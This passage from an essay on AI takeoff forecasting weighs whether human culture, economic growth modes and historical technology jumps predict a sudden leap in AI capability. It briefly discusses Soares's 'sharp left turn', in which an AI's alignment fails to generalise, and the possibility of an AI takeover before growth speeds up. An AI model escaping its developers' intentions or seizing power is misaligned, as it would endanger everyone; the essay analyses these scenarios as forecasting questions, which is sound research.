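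Yudkowsky himself considers it pointless to predict when AI will arrive from a graph of computing power, because he attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to algorithms. The benefit of additional hardware keeps changing as algorithms improve, so there is no fixed amount of hardware at which a machine becomes as intelligent as a person.

AI Impacts adds an economic objection. If more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would have a strong incentive to buy it early, and they would already be using enormous amounts by the time they approached human-level AI. Hardware could cause a jump only if the chance to gain so much from it appeared suddenly, perhaps because somebody had just found a much better algorithm, in which case the discontinuity would begin with the algorithm.

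Yudkowsky does allow that an AI design might begin to sustain its own improvement when somebody runs it on far more hardware, just as a reactor can become critical when workers add more of the same uranium bricks. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is, and the growth of hominin brains doesn't provide one.

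## Did human culture, rather than a better brain, cause the jump?

People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they could not have built a reactor or a rocket. Most of what has changed since then is the knowledge each generation inherits. Many researchers, including the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, therefore argue that humans pulled ahead of other animals when knowledge began to accumulate across generations. If they are right, the jump happened because people began to pass on more of what they learned, and a forecaster has to ask whether AI could go through a similar change.

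### Why human culture accumulates

Many animals learn from one another. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade macaques were also washing them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the taste, and by the 1980s some were digging secluded pools to avoid scroungers. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, which recounts this history, reports that even bees can learn from others what they could not work out alone.

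According to *The transition from animal to human culture*, animal traditions can spread and persist but generally don't improve or become more complex, whereas people keep refining and combining what they know. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes this build-up as a ratchet effect.

Accurate copying seems to matter most for building up culture. Lewis and Laland (2012) formally tested this widely held idea in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. They found that accumulation depended mainly on how accurately skills were passed on. Modifying and combining existing skills had less influence, and inventing entirely new ones hardly mattered.

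Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which people passed designs for paper aeroplanes or baskets along a chain. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk to one another. They could accumulate even when nobody understood why a design worked, as long as people copied the successful ones. Similarly, Henrich stresses in his book *The Secret of Our Success* that a society can follow elaborate rules for preparing food that protect it from poisoning, although nobody in it knows what the rules are for.

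### An illustrative threshold model

A toy model shows how much can depend on small differences in fidelity. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each generation keeps a share f of the knowledge it inherits, adds a share g by building on that knowledge, and discovers a fixed amount c from scratch:

next generation's knowledge = (f + g) × this generation's knowledge + c

If f + g is less than one, losses eventually cancel out gains and knowledge levels off at c ÷ (1 − f − g). If f + g is more than one, knowledge grows exponentially. In the table, g is always 0.02 and each population starts with no knowledge.

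| Share kept (f) | f + g | Knowledge after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 33c, no longer rising |
| 0.96 | 0.98 | 50c, no longer rising |
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 100c, no longer rising |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 1,000c, rising by c each generation |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | About 2,100,000c, rising 1% each generation |

Raising f from 0.95 to 0.97 triples the final amount of knowledge. Raising it another 0.02, to 0.99, multiplies knowledge about 21,000-fold. A small, smooth improvement in ability can therefore produce a large jump in the outcome. Doubling c only doubles the result in each row, which is consistent with Lewis and Laland's finding about invention. But raising g from 0.02 to 0.04 would have the same effect as raising f by 0.02. The model therefore can't show whether humans crossed the threshold by copying more accurately or by getting better at building on what they had copied.

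If f rose slowly, an observer would have some warning, because the level at which knowledge settles climbs more and more steeply as f approaches the threshold. Just above the threshold, growth would at first be too slow to notice within a lifetime. At 1% a generation, knowledge takes about 70 generations to double, or more than 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. The change would still look abrupt on a chart covering a million years.

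The archaeological record is less tidy than the model. Stone-tool techniques became much more complex within the last 600,000 years, yet later innovations in Africa still appeared and disappeared. This might happen in a population close to the threshold, which would gain knowledge when it was large and well connected and lose it when it shrank, but it might also happen in a population whose needs kept changing. Knowledge is also hard to measure. *Complexity and technological evolution* criticises researchers for using a count of outstanding scientific contributions as evidence that culture grows more complex, because the count does not measure complexity.

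### How brains and culture might drive each other

Culture could not have accumulated without brains able to learn and store it. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018) modelled how brains and culture might have evolved together. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals who had no knowledge and did not yet learn from others. A larger brain was a disadvantage in itself, but it could hold more useful knowledge, which helped the individual survive.

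Under a narrow set of conditions, accumulated knowledge began to favour brains that were better at learning from others, and those brains allowed still more knowledge to accumulate. The process could also reverse. In the mathematical version of the model, brains would shrink if copying became less accurate.

If this is what happened, culture and better brains are not rival explanations. But Muthukrishna and colleagues use a single number for a brain's size, complexity and organisation, so their model can't separate bigger brains from better-organised ones. The timing also fits poorly, because much of the brain growth came before stone tools show clear signs of accumulated know-how. If culture drove the earlier growth, it must have done so through simpler social learning, or through skills that leave few traces, such as finding food.

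The fidelity of cultural transmission depended on many abilities, which probably did not all appear at once. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* suggests that early improvements included shared attention, an understanding of other minds, and language. Later improvements, such as simplified methods, teaching and eventually compulsory schooling, were cultural.

In a comment on Pope's essay, one reader explores how much the brain still matters by imagining a species in which every parent could pass all its knowledge to its offspring. Meerkats with this ability might live much as they do now, only perhaps 30% more successfully. The reader calls the level a species would eventually reach its "knowledge ceiling" and questions whether this ceiling rose smoothly during hominin evolution. If it jumped, Yudkowsky could be right that a modest change in the brain greatly increased hominins'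 potential, even if culture took many generations to realise that potential.

### The sharp left turn

The dispute over culture matters to AI forecasting largely because of a prediction that the AI researcher Nate Soares calls the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he expects that some AI system will start to work well far outside its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world.

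Soares predicts that an AI's capability will suddenly become general, and that whatever made the AI behave as its developers wanted will fail to carry over, much as humans invented contraception although natural selection had favoured reproduction. The argument from past jumps bears mainly on the first claim. His prediction does not require the AI to redesign itself.

Soares's explanation is that accurate thinking has much the same structure in every field, so systems trained on very different tasks keep learning the same lessons. He adds that humans far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. But aircraft appeared long after human brains had stopped growing, so the sudden rise in those measures reflects accumulated knowledge at least as much as any change in the mind. He mentions the objection that culture explains the human jump, and that nothing already within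 our culture could repeat it, but chooses not to argue the point.

### Learning that died with the learner

Pope's 2023 essay makes that objection in detail. He argues that when animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, and that humans improved suddenly because culture began to preserve some of what people learned. He estimates that a brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. He concludes that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

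The arithmetic is right. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, which gives 1.26 billion adjustments at two per second, and a ten-thousandth of that is 126,000. The weak point is assuming that one adjustment in one brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection across a whole population. If a generation of selection were worth 126,000 brain adjustments, culture would have no advantage. The ten-thousandth is also a guess, and much of what people learn duplicates what others already know. But the general claim that culture can outpace genes doesn't depend on these figures, since people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains.

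Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, whose learning they keep, and relatively little to compare designs.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes little because each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest. Preserving their training would therefore save little, and developers have no inefficiency to remove that is comparable to evolution's billion-fold waste.

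Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two other ways. AI systems might start contributing more to AI research than people do, or they might rapidly gather new training data for themselves. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

Some critics say Pope has misdescribed evolution. Animals do pass on some of what they learn, and one commenter argued that Pope's theory should therefore predict that many other species would build civilisations. Pope answered that the ways animals pass on knowledge are "saturated", meaning that they give every generation roughly the same fixed advantage, so knowledge does not build up. In the toy model, this happens when f + g is below one.

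The answer saves his argument but does not explain what removed the limit in hominins. The commenter listed several possibilities, including an arms race to outwit one another, selection against aggression, and ideas becoming a new kind of replicator. A virus causes an epidemic once each case infects more than one other person on average, and ideas might likewise have taken off once each person who learned one passed it to more than one other on average. If researchers can't tell which of these causes mattered, they can't rule out something similar happening with AI.

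Other critics accept his history but reject the conclusion that evolution provides no evidence at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably have taken that as a sign that AI would develop gradually too. The sudden rise that actually happened must therefore count at least slightly in favour of a jump in AI. This logic is sound, but, as with Christiano's explanation, the evidence is weak if culture would have produced the human jump anyway.

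According to the same critique, Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff look a lot like culture. AI systems that improve AI research resemble people working out how to teach other people, and systems that seek out training data resemble people preparing lessons for their children. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that AI would gain as much as humans did from culture. The size of the gain depends on how much useful learning AI systems are failing to retain.

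### Possible equivalents of culture in AI

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but argues that Pope explained only part of what makes culture powerful. Pope discusses the need to produce and share ideas, but people also have to select the good ones and keep building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data.

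By January 2025, AI systems could learn in a similar way where a computer could check the results, as in chess or formal proofs. People can also improve their judgement in fields without such a check, such as philosophy or military strategy. Byrnes judged that public models did not yet combine selection and accumulation to any significant degree. A model could correct a mistake, but the correction lasted only while it stayed in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Permanent changes required further training. A healthy scientific community, by contrast, removes refuted ideas from its textbooks, and the next generation starts from the improved version.

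Some of this assessment is out of date. Byrnes wrote that AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, but it now has. AI can therefore go well beyond existing knowledge in at least one field, though mathematicians can use a new proof without the model that found it changing. By the time of the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, coding agents had improved enough to surprise the interviewer, but Byrnes was still discussing a qualitatively different next generation of AI, modelled more closely on the brain.

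Lasting memory would be the simplest equivalent of culture. A system that saves notes and consults them later keeps more of what it has worked out, which corresponds to a higher f in the toy model. Learning after deployment would go further by changing the model itself. Byrnes believes that changes to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can produce deeper understanding than text in a context window can. Another commenter on Pope's essay replied that developers can usually train a model on the results of its own reasoning, so the difference might not be a serious obstacle.

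Copies of an AI model that share what they learn could have an advantage humans lack. Every child has to learn to read from the beginning, because people cannot transfer a skill directly between brains. Copies of a model start with identical weights, so developers could in principle give all of them an improvement that one copy had made. Suppose 1,000 copies each learn one different useful thing a day. After a year, a copy working alone has learned 365 things, while a copy that also receives what the others learned has 365,000. The real gain would be smaller, because copies often learn the same things and some changes to a model interfere with others.

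A sudden gain might also come from knowledge that people have already written down. Early humans had to create their culture as they went, but AI developers can train models on much of the internet. One commenter calls this a "culture overhang". Once a model understood enough to plan its own learning and recognise the best sources, it might quickly learn far more from that text. Another commenter replied that developers can use each model to select or write training data for the next, which would spread the gain over several models.

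Whether any of these changes would cause a jump depends on how much learning AI systems now lose. As one reader summarised Pope's case, training used far more computing power than running the finished models did, so preserving everything they learned in use would add comparatively little. That premise weakens as models spend longer reasoning about each problem. A later commenter suggested that very long reasoning recreates evolution's arrangement, in which a great deal of thinking happens between updates. Someone pointed out in reply that developers can train on the reasoning itself, whereas evolution could not write an animal's experiences into its genes, and that the model does not go back to a blank state afterwards.

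There are also reasons to expect these abilities to arrive gradually. A participant in the same discussion argued that developers would make little use of self-directed learning while it was less efficient than ordinary training, then use it more as it improved. A jump would require a large and sudden improvement in the method, and such an improvement could happen in any other part of AI too. Byrnes himself would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

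In the toy model, gradual improvements in memory could still cause a break in the pace of progress, because developers could raise f in small steps and cross the threshold. The length of each round would also matter, as it does in Yudkowsky's reactor. A thousand rounds of 1% growth would take 25,000 years if each round took a human generation, 500 years if each required a new model and developers released one every six months, and less than three years if each took a day.

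Some rounds can't be that short. A commenter on Pope's essay imagines an AI that designs an experiment in an hour, while a person needs a week. The AI's design has a 75% chance of success and the person's 50%, but either experiment takes three weeks to run. Dividing the chance of success by the total time gives about 3.6 percentage points per day for the AI and 1.8 for the person, so the AI is only about twice as productive despite thinking much faster. If AI has a threshold like the one culture may have crossed, progress beyond it would probably be fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where computers can often check a result almost immediately.

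## What do the growth jumps at farming and industry predict?

Even after culture began to accumulate, the human economy grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Growth sped up with farming, about 10,000 years ago, and again with industry, about 200 years ago. Hanson treats both as precedents for AI. He extrapolates from the whole economy's growth, so his forecast doesn't depend on whether better brains or culture made humans exceptional.

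### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad DeLong had inferred it from population. Until recent centuries most people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced roughly twice as much. For the oldest dates, Hanson used genetic evidence that about 10,000 human ancestors were alive two million years ago.

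He found that three modes of steady exponential growth (hunting, farming and industry) fitted the estimates well. He placed the growth of animal brains before these three. Fossils suggest that the largest animals doubled in mass every 70 million years and that brains doubled in size relative to bodies every 50 million years, so the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years.

| Mode | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
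|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | 34 million years | |
| Humans as hunters | 2 million | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 10,000 | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 200 | 6.3 years in the model, about 15 in practice | 144 times in the model, about 60 in practice |

In Hanson's account, each new growth mode starts in a small part of the old economy. Many activities grow faster than the economy around them, but nearly all slow down as they run into its limits. Very rarely, one keeps up its pace until it makes up most of the economy, and total growth speeds up to match. When farming began, for example, only a few of the world's 4 million people farmed, but their numbers doubled every 900 years, while the number of hunters had been doubling every 250,000 years. A faster mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

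### From past modes to the next one

Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. The model's 6.3 years for industry is about 329 weeks, so:

next doubling time = 329 weeks ÷ speed-up

The three past speed-ups give doubling times of 2.2, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a wider range of a week to a month. The article cites speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and a current doubling time of 15 years, but those figures give three weeks to three months. Using the 6.3-year doubling time instead gives nine days to just over five weeks, which is closer to the published range.

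He estimates the length of the transition in a similar way. The switch to farming took a few thousand years and the switch to industry a few centuries, in each case much less time than the old economy took to double. Output now doubles in decades, so the next switch should take a few years at most. If it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would start doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might then grow a million-fold in another two years. That would probably count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, which classes a takeoff as slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

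The date is harder to estimate. Hanson counted in 2008 that the economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make the next mode overdue. But brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasts 16 doublings, the next mode would begin in about 2075. Hanson also tested his three-mode model using only data up to 1900. It gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but dated industry's dominance 40 years later than the full data did.

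The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is falsely precise, because another model that fits the past almost as well gives a much wider range. Hanson also fitted a simpler model with four modes, including one between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. Its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for the three-mode model. It splits the industrial revolution into two steps, with speed-ups of only 15 and 4 times, so the next mode's doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), gave a range of one month to four years.

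The preferred model also relies on a growth rate that the world has never reached. In the model, the industrial mode draws level with farming in 2020, when output should be growing at the average of the two rates and doubling in about 12.5 years. The most recent doubling took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The prediction depends heavily on this starting figure. If the calculation starts from today's doubling time of about 25 years, speed-ups of 60 to 250 times give a new doubling time of five weeks to five months, which would still be extraordinary.

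In the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson concluded that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. In the debate reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

### A faster economy or one dominant AI

Hanson's precedents concern the growth rate of a whole economy, and they offer little support for one AI overtaking everyone else. In IEEE Spectrum he argues that only a change affecting nearly every kind of work could speed up total growth so much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of US output. Wages took about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could do most mental work as well as people would be enough to cause such a jump. Their owners could build more of them faster than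 parents can raise children, and each would cost less as computers became cheaper. On his account, growth could jump even if the machines never became much cleverer than people.

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from 2008, he argues that each new growth mode gave its pioneers a smaller advantage than the last, and suggests three reasons:

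- The number of generations in each doubling time has fallen, so if a head start lasts for a fixed share of a doubling, pioneers have fewer generations in which to pull ahead.
- People have become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread without its holders displacing everyone else.
- Economies depend on one another more. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more on the rest of the world.

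He acknowledges that the first reason depends on the length of a generation. If a generation of AI took days, many could fit into even a two-week doubling. A commenter on the post pointed out that farming and industrial techniques were hard to hide, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers. Both points weaken the comparison, but neither shows that one developer would win.

In the debate Hanson also used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, as well as a few key insights. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's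 case differed from the two earlier occasions when something had taken over the world, by which he did not mean farming or industry. He attributed the difference largely to how strongly each improvement feeds back into the process that makes the next one. He and Hanson were drawing on different precedents, and we can't use Hanson's economic record to choose between them.

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that even if a growth forecast is correct, an AI takeover could happen before growth speeds up.

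### Has the economy failed the doubling test before?

A broader version of Christiano's test, which applies to any period, is whether output ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports two apparent cases, both long before industry. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, but the records for that period are sparse.

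The industrial revolution passed Christiano's test because the doubling time shortened in stages. The two early cases are tentative, since AI Impacts relied mostly on DeLong's series and, according to a note from May 2020, its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. Even so, they show that a takeoff too abrupt to pass the test may have precedents.

In Hanson's model, too, the transition to farming is sharp and the transition to industry is smooth. He suggests that farming replaced hunting because they competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry helped farming, and better farming freed workers for industry. By this reasoning, AI that replaced workers would bring a sharper change than AI that made their work more valuable.

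### Smooth acceleration instead of separate modes

Perhaps there were no separate modes at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models world output since 10,000 BC as a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Without the random shocks that he adds, the core of the model is:

growth rate = s × output^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, because it has more people and resources to produce new ideas. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 3.2 times as long as the first.

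Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Since infinite output is physically impossible, he reads the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could either surge or collapse. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* translates the forecast into a 50% chance that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

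The model fits most of history well, but not the past two centuries. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman fits it only to the data before each date and compares its predictions with actual output. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. The 19th century therefore looks like a real break, which favours Hanson's view, while recent growth has been slower than the smooth curve implies. For output to reach infinity in 2047 without further shocks, it would have to double within about nine years of 2019, but at current growth rates doubling will take about 25 years.

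Hanson had also tried a smooth accelerating curve, and found an average error of 10%. He and Roodman may disagree partly because Roodman left out everything before 10,000 BC, since the figures are so conjectural. Roodman also criticises most work in this field, including Hanson's, for not stating how large and how independent a model's errors should be. A curve can pass close to every point and still be wrong if it is too high or too low for centuries at a time.

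In the discussion beneath *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. But he points out that Hanson's growth modes also lead towards a singularity, so the future need not be any calmer. If the next mode lasted ten doublings of two weeks each, it would end after 20 weeks. If the one after it were 150 times faster, it would finish its ten doublings in less than a day. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the series eventually.

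### How reliable are the ancient figures?

Both models depend on economic growth rates from thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that nobody knows these rates and calls most of the data on growth before modern times "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC in one influential study came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found little support for a long, smooth acceleration and thought a one-off change around the industrial revolution fit the evidence at least as well.

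Christiano's reply, posted beneath the essay, shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, turning 4 million people into more than 50 billion. Growth must therefore have been much slower before the year 1. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, to 400 million people. That is far more plausible, and it leaves very little evidence for acceleration.

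Christiano accepted that these figures were too noisy to use, but he thought this didn't weaken the case for smooth acceleration. A model with separate growth modes needs more adjustable parameters, and he thought it fitted the data after 1500 badly. A comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gives population growth of 0.18% a year in the period up to 1700 and 0.41% from 1700 to 1820, so the acceleration began before most of the world had any factories.

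Garfinkel answered that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for different reasons, such as human evolution, new farmland and organised research. He also suspected that potatoes and maize from the Americas had caused much of the population growth after 1500, which would make that period a poor guide to any underlying trend. Christiano thought a distinct break at farming was plausible because growing food is fundamentally different from finding it. He thought a smooth change was more likely for industry, given its long list of causes, unless those causes had all shifted together.

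Neither thought the record could settle the matter. Christiano summed up the historical pattern as "maybe, maybe not", which is still a much higher chance of acceleration than most people assume. *A note on historical economic growth* also describes the data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

Newer work uses better data from recent centuries and looks at productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains two units a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% once productivity reaches 200. The yearly gain itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also finds that steady additions fit better than constant percentage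 growth across countries and periods, and that professional forecasts follow the same pattern. These results support occasional breaks in growth, but they divide the industrial jump into several smaller ones. They also count against Hanson's assumption that growth within a mode is exponential.

A comment on *Hyperbolic growth* suggests that the fastest growth may already be over. World output grew by about 6% in 1965 but only about 3.5% a year three doublings later, a slowdown the commenter considers unprecedented. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the slowdown in a way that allows growth to speed up again. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, more output could again lead to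 more workers, and growth might accelerate. This causal reason to expect faster growth does not depend on the accuracy of the ancient figures.

### Is output over time the wrong graph?

Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on whether the figures are accurate. Human brains of much the same design did the thinking throughout Hanson's farming and industrial modes, so Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect a curve of output over time to continue once an AI can redesign itself. He would rather plot how much improvement each unit of thought produces.

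He found it especially odd to predict the same one-month doubling time for intelligence-raising drugs and for a self-improving superintelligence. He thought this was far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the superintelligence. He added that house prices had risen for years and then fallen without any deep change in their causes, so a long trend may not continue even in ordinary conditions.

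Hanson answered that his forecast was unconditional. He claimed that past transitions were a reasonable guide for someone who did not know what the next one would be, not that every innovation would speed up growth by the same amount. He also pointed out that his analysis drew on established work in the social sciences, while Yudkowsky relied on his own new, untested theory. People who were not convinced by that theory could reasonably keep using the historical pattern.

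Yudkowsky replied that a series of growth modes describes what happened without explaining it, so it cannot contradict a theory of the causes. That is true, but his own theory still lacks the supporting data that Hanson had asked for. Hanson's defence also has a weakness, because an unconditional forecast averages over many possible innovations and becomes less useful once there is good reason to expect a particular one. If AI is the next great change, the relevant question is how growth responds when machines replace human labour, and neither farming nor industry did that across the whole economy.

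With so few cases, both the pattern and any explanation of it are uncertain. On *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Holtz objects that two transitions in human history are too few to establish a law. Ege Erdil, who had built a model of such transitions, replied that there is no better basis for assuming today's growth rate will last forever.

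## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

World output has sped up too few times to show how often jumps happen, but there are many more cases in technology. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts used its years-of-progress measure to look for inventions that had jumped far ahead of an earlier trend.

### How the survey worked

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, online searches for pictures of abrupt graphs, and a public appeal. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. They then looked for measures that each invention should have affected. If someone told them that fishing hooks had suddenly become stronger, they might look for data on the strength of hooks and on how many fish a single hook could catch. They never finished investigating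 around fifty of the suggestions, and they left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

For each new record, AI Impacts estimated the trend from the earlier data alone. It switched to a faster trend only after two surprising records in a row.

A study of 38 trends found 63 events that put at least one of them ten or more years ahead of its earlier pace. Ten of these events caused jumps that were both large (at least a century of earlier progress) and robust (a clear break with an established trend). The other 53 caused smaller or less certain jumps.

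| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
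| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

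Katja Grace, who led much of this work, warns in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that much of the data is unreliable, but says she would be surprised if corrections added more than three jumps to the list of ten, or removed more than three.

### Bombs, aircraft, cables and superconductors

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT had doubled twice, from around 0.5 to 2. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki reached about 4,500, a jump of about eleven more doublings.

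Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump in explosive power. Fission releases far more energy from a given mass than any chemical reaction, and it works as a weapon only above a critical mass. By the time physicists realised that a fission bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars doing so. But the new bombs were not clearly a cheaper way of causing an explosion, so explosive power per dollar may not have jumped.

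The 1919 flight was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner, but aircraft had become fast gradually. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. But early aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and all of that progress appeared in the record at once when one could finally fly far enough. When AI Impacts tracked airspeed records directly, it found no jump of ten years or more until 1956.

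The pattern recurred with missiles in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed, and one that can cross the Atlantic must travel at roughly 7,000 knots. The previous record for carrying a weapon across was 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. A discontinuity in one measure can therefore be predictable from another.

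The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took more than a week. For a message of 140 characters, this put the telegraph two millennia ahead of the trend, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts also multiplied the amount of information sent per second by the distance it travels, and on that measure found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015.

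The jump in superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, is harder to explain by the choice of measure. The first one, found in 1911, worked at up to 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record temperature then rose by about 0.4 degrees a year. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductors much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers abandoned the usual alloys and found a copper-based ceramic that worked at around that limit. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year, and from then on the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

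### What the jumps had in common

A jump often came with a lasting change of pace, as it did for superconductors. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She thinks a jump may therefore be a sign of faster progress to come, though she wants someone to check this more carefully. The faster progress may also not last. Five record-breaking pyramids raised the maximum height from 13 metres to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

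Jumps were also more common in a product's features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its main job, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps in each of the 16 feature trends, compared with 0.7 in each of the other 22. None of the six measures of main performance had a large jump. Neither did the three measures of overall value, although poor data made jumps in those especially hard to detect.

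The Paris Gun shows that one feature of a technology can jump without much practical benefit. Germany used the gun in the First World War to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, and its shells rose to 42 kilometres, nearly six times the previous altitude record. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and kept wearing out its barrel. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians.

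Fame was a poor guide to which inventions had caused jumps. Penicillin made syphilis much easier to treat, but AI Impacts found no jump in the decline of American deaths or cases. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, and two obscure earlier gins may have caused much larger jumps.

### Why these counts are not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had asked people for examples that looked sudden, so this share is not the probability that an ordinary technology will have such a jump. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound, but even that is uncertain because it studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed other jumps.

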